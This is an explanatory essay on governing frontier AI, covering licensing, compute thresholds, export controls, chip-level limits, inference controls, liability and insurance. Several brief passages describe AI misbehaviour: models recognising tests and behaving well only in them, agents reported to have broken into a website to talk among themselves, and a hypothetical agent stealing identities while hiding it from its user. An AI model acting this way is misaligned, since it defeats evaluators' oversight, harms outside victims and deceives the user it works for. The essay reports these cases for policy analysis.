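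Another difficulty is Knightian uncertainty, in which people don't know the odds and may not even know all the possible outcomes. Drug trials mostly deal with risks whose odds can be estimated. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. This works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. Three thousand harmless answers to typical questions don't support the same conclusion about a chatbot, because an attacker will ask unusual ones.

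AI risks can also spread. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 until 2004, when its manufacturer withdrew it after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The approval process had failed badly, but ending sales did stop new patients from taking the drug. Withdrawing an AI model would not stop new people from using it if its weights were already on thousands of computers. The model may also harm people who never used it, just as people who refuse a vaccine can infect others. And some AI dangers could arise during development, before the developer had applied for approval.

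Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and wait for better testing methods, which could solve some of these problems. Some partial fixes are available now. A regulator could license a specific configuration of weights, tools and inference compute, and require a new application after a large change. The FRONTIER Act already needs something like this, because it gives its regulator 180 days to define a "substantial modification". Drug law also addresses danger during development, by requiring a company to get the FDA's permission before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The AI equivalent would be a permit to train a model or to start using it internally.

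The uncertainty about harms is harder to fix. Better tests would help, but learning about the harms takes years, and people who expect dangerous models soon don't think governments have that long. They might accept a crude licence now and improve it later. The risk, on Carpenter and Ezell's argument, is that a regulator that approves a model on weak tests may give the public more confidence than the tests justify.

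### What an imperfect test would do

An example with illustrative figures helps show what a licence could achieve. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous. The test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

The regulator would approve an average of 0.2 dangerous models a year, or about one every five years, compared with one a year without licensing. It would also hold back 10% of the 19 safe models, or about two a year. The test would stop four-fifths of the dangerous models, but the chance that at least one gets through over five years is still about 67%.

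Most of the models that fail would be safe. In an average year the test flags 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so a developer whose model has failed can truthfully say that it has about a 70% chance of being safe. That will make refusals unpopular and tempt the regulator to allow a second attempt. The outcome then depends heavily on the rules for retesting.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back each year |
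|---|---|---|
| No test | One a year | None |
| One test | One every 5 years | 1.9 |
| One test, with a second attempt after failing | One about every 3 years | 0.2 |
| Two tests, and the model must pass both | One every 25 years | 3.6 |

The last two rows assume that the two tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. If the second test tends to miss the same dangerous models as the first, requiring both adds very little safety. A second attempt could also be worse than the table suggests, because a developer might adjust its model just enough to pass without making it any less dangerous. And if models learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, the miss rate could rise a lot without the regulator noticing. At a miss rate of 80%, a dangerous model would get through about every 15 months.

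The single test stops 0.8 dangerous models a year but delays 1.9 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, it is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 25 times. Someone who fears a catastrophe will find either threshold easy to meet, but someone who expects a bad but repairable accident may not, especially if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off.

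### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Many economists distrust licensing because it can keep newcomers out. An application costs roughly the same for any company, so it is a bigger burden for a small one. Large companies can also hire people who know the regulator, and may help to write the rules. When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. Schiff wrote in September 2026 that he was glad the biggest AI companies "are clamoring for regulation", but a critic would see their support as a reason to examine the regulation closely.

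In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modelled an approval agency that responds to political pressure and learns about products as evidence comes in. He showed that such an agency could favour established producers even if the industry had no hold over it. Having an honest regulator therefore does not fully answer the objection that licensing favours established companies.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies or give them lighter duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer below the two upper tiers would mainly have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. The sponsors argue, in part, that people should be building new technologies "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Most start-ups would be well below the compute threshold anyway, because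 they build products on other companies' models. Training a frontier model already costs so much that a licence would probably do little more to keep newcomers out.

Anthropic's draft is also some evidence against the suspicion that licences would mainly benefit the leading companies. If they did, a leading company might be expected to ask for them, but Anthropic proposed a system in which the government would have to go to court to block its models. One company's bill isn't conclusive, though, and Anthropic may have feared this administration more than it feared competitors.

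The objection seems most serious for companies just behind the leaders, which are big enough to need a licence but would struggle to recover from being refused one. It is also serious for developers of open-weight models. They can't promise to monitor users or withdraw a model after release, so a regulator applying the same standard to everyone would refuse them more often. People who think published weights are too dangerous want licensing to have this effect, while people who see open-weight models as the main competition to a few rich companies object to it.

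### Delay

Every applicant has to wait for a review, including those with safe models. Suppose that in the illustrative example each review takes two months and a wrongly refused model loses another six. The 19 safe models would lose a total of 38 months a year to ordinary reviews, but only about 11 to wrongful refusals. A regulator that wanted to reduce these delays would therefore do better to speed up its reviews than to pass more doubtful models.

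A licensing agency would need enough staff to review applications quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, lists what the new office would have to do even without approving any models. The office would license the verifiers and write the rules for revoking those licences, review incident reports, keep the thresholds up to date, and advise on emergency orders. A licensing agency would have to do all of this and review applications too.

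Supporters of licensing can point out that the FDA faced the same complaint. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, and in return it has committed to deadlines, now usually ten months for an ordinary new drug and six for an urgent one. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers fees. But a model that was at the frontier when its developer applied might be ordinary ten months later. An AI regulator would need to decide within weeks, which might be possible because it would deal with only a few companies.

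A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. If the developer may then go ahead, an understaffed agency will let models through without checking them, and a company could benefit from lobbying to keep the agency's budget small. If the developer has to wait, the agency has little reason to hurry. A compromise would be to let the developer offer the model to a limited number of customers from its own servers while the review continues, since it could still withdraw the model. That would not work for open weights, which can't be withdrawn once released.

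### Models that never leave the company

A licence for release does not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Such a model can still write the company's code, help to train its successor, and attack outside computers if it escapes the company's control. The coalition's letter from ARI criticises companies for not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Irwin reported that OpenAI agents broke into a German website in May 2026 and turned it into a message board for one another, and that company officials reportedly knew for weeks without telling the public.

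Licensing might even make this problem worse. If a model needs months of review before release but none before internal use, a company has a reason to use its best models internally for longer before releasing them. Its staff would benefit from the models, while outsiders would know less about what they could do.

The SAFE AI Act requires models to be tested before internal use. The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to tell the government about catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and would allow an emergency order to suspend a model's development as well as its release. Reporting is a lighter burden than testing, but it depends on the company recognising the danger and admitting to it.

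A rule requiring testing before internal use has to define when use begins. Developers run a model throughout training and must run it to test it, so the rule can't prohibit all use before testing. Lawmakers could define use as starting when a model gets access to the internet or to the company's research systems. An outside regulator would have no way of knowing when a company gave a model that access, which is the best argument for placing evaluators inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants for decades. It limits how long each inspector can stay at one site, because inspectors who work beside the same people for years may start to see things their way.

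## Controls on computing power

An outside inspector may not be able to tell when a company starts using a new model internally, but can hardly miss the data centre where the company trained it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the founding case for regulating AI through its hardware. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, whereas people can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing and send them across any border.

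Several features of compute make it easier to control. Frontier training takes place in large, power-hungry data centres, which are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count the chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia is the leading designer, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

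Outsiders already count some AI chips. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together, they had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Sastry and colleagues thought that governments could use compute to see who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards beneficial projects, and enforce prohibitions. The 19 authors disagreed about which of these policies were desirable. They also advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. They argue that chips are a practical place to apply a structural control, which leaves open whether a government needs one.

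### Reporting above a threshold

The least restrictive control requires developers to tell the government about any model above a compute threshold. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

A developer can work out the figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

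training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Leading models used around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much data, the size of the model decides which laws apply:

| Parameters | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just under the EU threshold |
| 200 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above the EU threshold, below the US state threshold |
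| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above both |

The smallest of these models would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would hardly change how dangerous it was. The formula also counts only the parameters that process each token. Many recent models use a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so a very large model can have a modest compute total.

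Someone who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

Outsiders often don't know how much computing power was used to train a model. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A legal duty to report compute would fill these gaps even if the government did nothing else with the figures.

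### Checks on cloud customers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to require this in the United States. In a later version, cloud companies would also secure the models they host, keep records, verify what customers tell them and help enforce the rules.

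Having cloud companies monitor their customers suits training, because a customer who uses thousands of chips for weeks is easy to notice. But a customer could split a project among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole project. A developer that owns its data centres would also be monitoring itself.

Running a finished model is harder to supervise than training one, because a cloud company may handle a huge number of small requests, many of them written by software. Examining those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than recording the size of a training run.

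### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls deny chips to whole countries. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. These rules apply to hardware, unlike the US order of June 2026 about Anthropic's models. Caputo points out that export controls, like compute thresholds, assume that the most capable AI comes from the largest training runs.

China has far less computing power than the United States. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls can't explain the whole difference, because American companies have also spent heavily on data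 centres.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, that would buy 75,000 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% utilization in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. Smuggled chips probably end up with many different buyers, so this is an upper limit on what they could do, but $3 billion of chips is clearly enough to matter.

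Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating.

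Smuggling weakens the claim that chips are easy to count. A manufacturer knows how many chips it made and who first bought them, but after a few resales it may not know where they are.

### Limits built into chips

Engineers could build some of the enforcement into the chips themselves. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a book-length essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, compares this with modern phones, many of which accept only approved system software and become useless to a thief. It describes several similar features for AI chips:

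- A chip could prove roughly where it is. One method is to have it answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. A slow reply proves nothing, since the delay could have other causes.
- A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
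- A chip could stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its permission. If each permission covered only a little work, the regulator could shut down a model by declining to send the next one.
- A chip could produce a coded certificate of the software, data and amount of compute that a developer used in training.

*Keep the Future Human* argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Sastry and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, writing that some ideas were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* estimated that proof that a model ran inside a sealed part of a chip was two to three years away, and that hardware certificates for individual answers needed five to ten more years of research.

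Even a technically perfect lock on AI chips would have political problems. Whoever held the keys could switch off data centres in other countries, which gives those countries a reason to buy chips without locks or make their own. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks, together with leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power. They suggest requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start. That would make abuse harder, but it would also let any one party block a run for bad reasons. Neither measure would affect the millions of chips that companies have already installed without such features.

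### Caps on training and use

A cap is the most restrictive of these controls. *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping the total compute that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a model can run at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s could do at full speed. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ operations a second. The caps are meant mainly to prevent superintelligence, and the essay pairs them with licensing and much stricter liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

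The training cap would affect developers almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is already 94% of the limit, and the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing a cap by limiting how quickly chips can exchange data. Chips that work together on a large training run have to share results constantly. Chips with slow connections could still do small jobs well but would work poorly in a giant cluster.

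Like other limits on inputs, a cap restricts harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Keep the Future Human concedes that faster chips would make the cap apply to ever smaller clusters, and that better algorithms might require a lower limit or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

### Getting the same capability from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the number needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. If that factor is rounded to three, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have to cut its threshold to a ninth over those two years. The computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor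 of about 1.4 each year, so at the 2.8 rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6.5 million to match in two years.

Two open-weight models show how poorly compute can predict capability. Meta reported training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then gave V3 extra training in reasoning and released the result in January 2025 as R1. R1 scored higher than the Llama model on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare models over time, even though V3 had taken less than a tenth of Llama's compute and was below the EU threshold.

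The same trend limits how long a cap could delay a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability would need 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and a government caps training at 10²⁷. If efficiency keeps improving 2.8-fold a year, developers could reach the capability under the cap in about 2.2 years. Without the cap, growing compute and better methods together would get them there in about 11 months, so the cap would delay them by about a year and a quarter. The delay might be longer, because researchers need compute to discover better methods and a cap could slow them down. Whether the delay would justify the cap depends on what people would do with the extra time.

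Developers can also use more compute after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model has to answer in one attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. Each answer then takes more compute, so a cap on how fast models run would still limit how many people could use the capability.

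Another route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". In an early example from 2023, Stanford researchers made a cheap imitation of ChatGPT. If a developer trained a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of a teacher's output, the student's own training would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.5% of the EU threshold. The student wouldn't match its teacher at everything, but it could come close on the tasks its developer chose. A law could count the teacher's compute too, if the regulator could prove which model had produced the training data.

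Caputo worried in January 2025 that pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, was running out of useful data. If capability came from elsewhere, more companies could reach the frontier and regulators would no longer know whom to watch. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra shows that total training compute has kept growing since then. But Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that these totals combine pretraining with later stages, so they can't show whether pretraining is still the main source of progress.

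### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large training budgets will eventually give developers very little advantage. Their model compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a large one that increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

They measure performance by "loss", which is lower when a model predicts text better. They take the relationship between loss (L) and training compute (C) from earlier research:

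L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because human writing is never completely predictable. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the remaining distance to the floor, so the gains shrink as a model gets closer. For a developer that starts with $1,000 in 2017, when they reckon that budget was enough for a leading model, the equations give these results:

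| Year | Large developer's spending | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2020 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 2022 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 2027 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, even though the large developer outspends the small one by more and more. With an older version of the scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

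If this is right, governments have what Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window", during which a few large organisations are well ahead and rules can focus on them. Afterwards, restricting total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming common. Gundlach and colleagues suggest governments would then need much more capacity to monitor AI, or have to regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or new research.

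This result should be treated with caution because the model assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms, while leading companies keep many of theirs secret. The model also describes AI that learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether it applies to AI that learns from its own attempts at a task or from data generated by other AI systems. Both methods are now important parts of training.

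A small improvement in how well a model predicts can also greatly improve what it can do. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and the second about 13%. A slight advantage might also decide a contest between an attacker and a defender.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether cheap models catch up with the best ones. The gap between the best models overall and models that were cheap to run closed quickly. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. So there is stronger evidence that cheap models become good enough to matter than that they catch up completely.

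### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between closed and open-weight models is a more direct test, because it shows how soon the public can download capabilities that only a few companies could offer before. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

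Kimi was 64 days behind the leading models when its weights came out in November. Several other important open-weight models were two to six months behind when they appeared, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130, so Kimi's lag isn't unusual. These lags compare only public models, and the leading companies may have had better ones in private.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, where the danger is more obvious. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October for the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

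A model that is six months behind can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues reported that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

These lags complicate the case for export controls. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best public model is only about three months behind. Chinese developers may have kept up partly by renting chips abroad, using smuggled ones or distilling American models, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The chip shortage may limit how many people Chinese companies can serve more than it limits the quality of their best models.

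### How many models a threshold covers

While efficiency gains let some capable models stay below a fixed threshold, growing budgets push more and more models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there would be. They projected the total compute available for training and assumed that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year:

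| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

The medians imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. An agency that planned for 17 a year would need to double its capacity within two years or take longer over each model. A separate projection from Epoch AI is similar, with about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. xAI released the first model above that level, Grok-3, in February 2025.

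The forecast for the highest threshold has held up so far. Kumar and Manning predicted that zero to five models would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and no public estimate had exceeded it by early December. This isn't a strong test, because many leading models have no public figure. Kumar and Manning also checked that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they built it using data from those years, which weakens the check.

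Counting the models above even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is difficult. An older count by Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, but Epoch had to estimate compute from benchmark scores where developers hadn't published details. Those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch assumed it does when making them.

A regulator could keep its workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. If the rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, Kumar and Manning expect it to apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be covered today, would be exempt once someone trained a model with more than 10²⁷. That exemption makes sense if the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences, but much less sense if the danger is that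 a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, since the explanation is no less dangerous when better models exist.

### Controlling inference instead

If capability increasingly comes from how people run models, regulators could try to govern inference directly. *Beyond Training* rated 20 ways of doing so, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

| Readiness | Number of methods | Examples |
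|---|---|---|
| Available now | 15 | Metering each request, identifying account holders, limiting how fast a customer can use a model, switching a model off |
| Two to three years | 2 | Proving that a model ran in a sealed part of a chip |
| Five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

"Available now" means at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. A company that meters requests to bill its customers could report the same numbers to a regulator, but the regulator would have to trust the company's meter. A second person independently rated seven of the methods, agreeing on five and differing by one level on the other two, so the ratings are reasonably consistent but partly a matter of judgement.

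The methods work much less well against people who try to cheat. None of the 20 was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Someone who modifies an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company can still refuse to host the result. These methods would therefore mostly govern companies that are willing to cooperate and customers who use models through them, which covers a great deal of ordinary AI use but not the people security agencies worry about most.

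### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. In their view, a threshold only has to serve as what Kumar and Manning call an "initial filter", identifying which models to test. The test results then determine what happens next. A small developer can tell in minutes that it is nowhere near 10²⁵ FLOP and needn't do anything more.

This is a good defence of a reporting rule, under which the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to file some paperwork. It doesn't work for a cap, because a cap has no second stage and the harmless model never gets built.

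A compute filter can also miss dangerous models. EU law partly addresses this because, according to Caputo, the European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. But officials have to notice the model first, and Caputo expects that in practice they will rely on the threshold to decide where to look.

Governments can also update a threshold, and the EU's AI Office, for example, can raise or lower its own. Raising it keeps the number of covered models manageable. But as training gets cheaper, regulators would have to lower it to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability, and that would quickly bring in many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning count 19 notable models above 10²⁴ FLOP as early as 2023. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. A regulator could instead use a high threshold for frontier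 models and separate rules for particular dangers, such as tests of any model trained on detailed data about viruses.

### A cap in one country

A national cap binds only the companies within that country's reach. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving, so it calls for an international agreement. The United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, then agree on limits that each could verify. The essay argues that verification would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate, because so few can make advanced chips.

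The United States could do more alone than most countries, since it has most of the world's AI compute and a good deal of influence over chipmakers. It could require foreign buyers to accept the same cap. But if it stopped its own companies while Chinese ones carried on, a three-month lead might not last long. Chinese developers would probably slow down without new American models to learn from, though nobody knows by how much.

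An agreement would also need a way to find hidden chips. The smuggling through Malaysia happened while the US government was trying to prevent it, and under a global cap a secret data centre would be worth even more to its owner. Inspectors could probably still find a cluster of 100,000 chips from its electricity use, but as algorithms improve, they would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

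## The case for relying on liability, disclosure and resilience

Licences and compute caps require a government to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone is harmed. People who prefer after-the-fact oversight doubt that officials know enough about AI to decide this well. They would instead make developers pay for the damage they cause (liability), make them reveal what they know about their models (disclosure), and help banks, hospitals and software companies withstand attacks and accidents (resilience). Most supporters want more than one of these, but they disagree about which to rely on most.

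### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. The usual standard is *negligence*, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a company that tests a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. To win a negligence case, the machines' owners would have to show that the company should have contained the worm better. Evidence that competitors ran such tests on more isolated computers would help, because courts treat industry practice as a guide to what is reasonable.

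Under *strict liability*, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The law already applies this standard to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants the same standard for frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably agree, but judges rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, so a legislature would probably have to act.

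The choice between negligence and strict liability matters because Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to apply negligence narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably consider whether an AI company had used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a capable model at all. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that second question itself, because it will pay for the damage whether or not it was negligent.

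Negligence law can also leave victims with nobody to sue. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fake emails and hides this from the user, who has done nothing careless. To sue the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution it should have taken, and there may not be one. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be wrongful for a human and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. This would resolve much of the uncertainty about responsibility for AI agents, because a court could decide who pays without finding that anyone was careless.

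### Acting without agreement about the risk

Suppose one official thinks a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is $10 million on the first estimate and $100,000 on the second. A licensing agency has to settle on one of these estimates, or a figure between them, before it can decide which precautions to require. Under strict liability, the agency doesn't have to choose. The developer makes its own estimate, spends on safety accordingly, and pays for any damage the model causes, even if it is larger than the developer expected.

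Weil counts this among the basic advantages of liability because experts disagree so strongly about the dangers of AI. Liability also makes use of what developers know. A company that will pay for any accident has a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers, whereas meeting a regulator's requirements leaves it little reason to do more. This is especially valuable for frontier AI because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, as Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A regulator therefore has no complete list of precautions to enforce. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that cases go to many courts, which an industry may find harder to influence than a single agency.

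But if developers make the estimates, the most optimistic developer will be the most willing to go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which an auction's highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the example, a developer that believes the 1 in 100,000 figure will release the model even if the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Damages awarded after the accident might make the next developer more cautious, but they would come too late to prevent that accident.

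Lawsuits are also slow, and most cases settle before a court has made a clear rule. Weil responds that legislatures should write the liability rules now, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, not only to those already awarded. A negligence standard can discourage safety research, since a company that investigates a danger creates records that victims could use against it. Strict liability reduces this problem because victims no longer need to prove that the company was careless.

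The 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI are an example of liability in use, although the states sued under consumer protection laws and not as injured victims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating the company in June. At least eight states had sued by October, which is quick by legal standards. If the states win, they will show that courts can hold an AI developer responsible for injuries to individual users. A company of OpenAI's size can probably pay for those harms, so the cases won't test whether liability could deter a catastrophe.

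### When the developer cannot pay

If a firm worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it is judgment-proof for damages above $10 billion. It therefore expects to pay only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The other 99% of the expected harm falls on other people.

This affects which precautions the firm will take. Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million and halves the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so it is clearly worth buying. Whether it is worth buying for the firm depends on the firm's size:

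| Value of the firm | Damages it expects to pay | Share of the expected harm | What it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10% | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 100% | $5 billion |

The smallest firm would spend $500 million to save $50 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the measure. The middle firm would break even, and only the largest has a financial incentive to buy it. The problem is much less serious for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars, than for a small developer with an equally dangerous model. Even a very rich firm might escape paying if the disaster were bad enough to stop the courts from working. Judges also sometimes limit damages they consider enormous or impossible to define, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

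### Compulsory insurance

One reply, proposed by Weil, is to require developers by law to hold liability insurance, with the amount rising as models gain dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it, or persuade investors to put up enough capital to do without insurance. The insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the developer would start paying for the risk immediately instead of after a disaster.

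Weil acknowledges that requiring insurance is partly before-the-fact regulation. An insurer that refused to cover a model would block its release as effectively as a licensing agency could. But an insurer loses business if it is too strict and pays claims if it is too lenient, whereas an official loses no money for either mistake.

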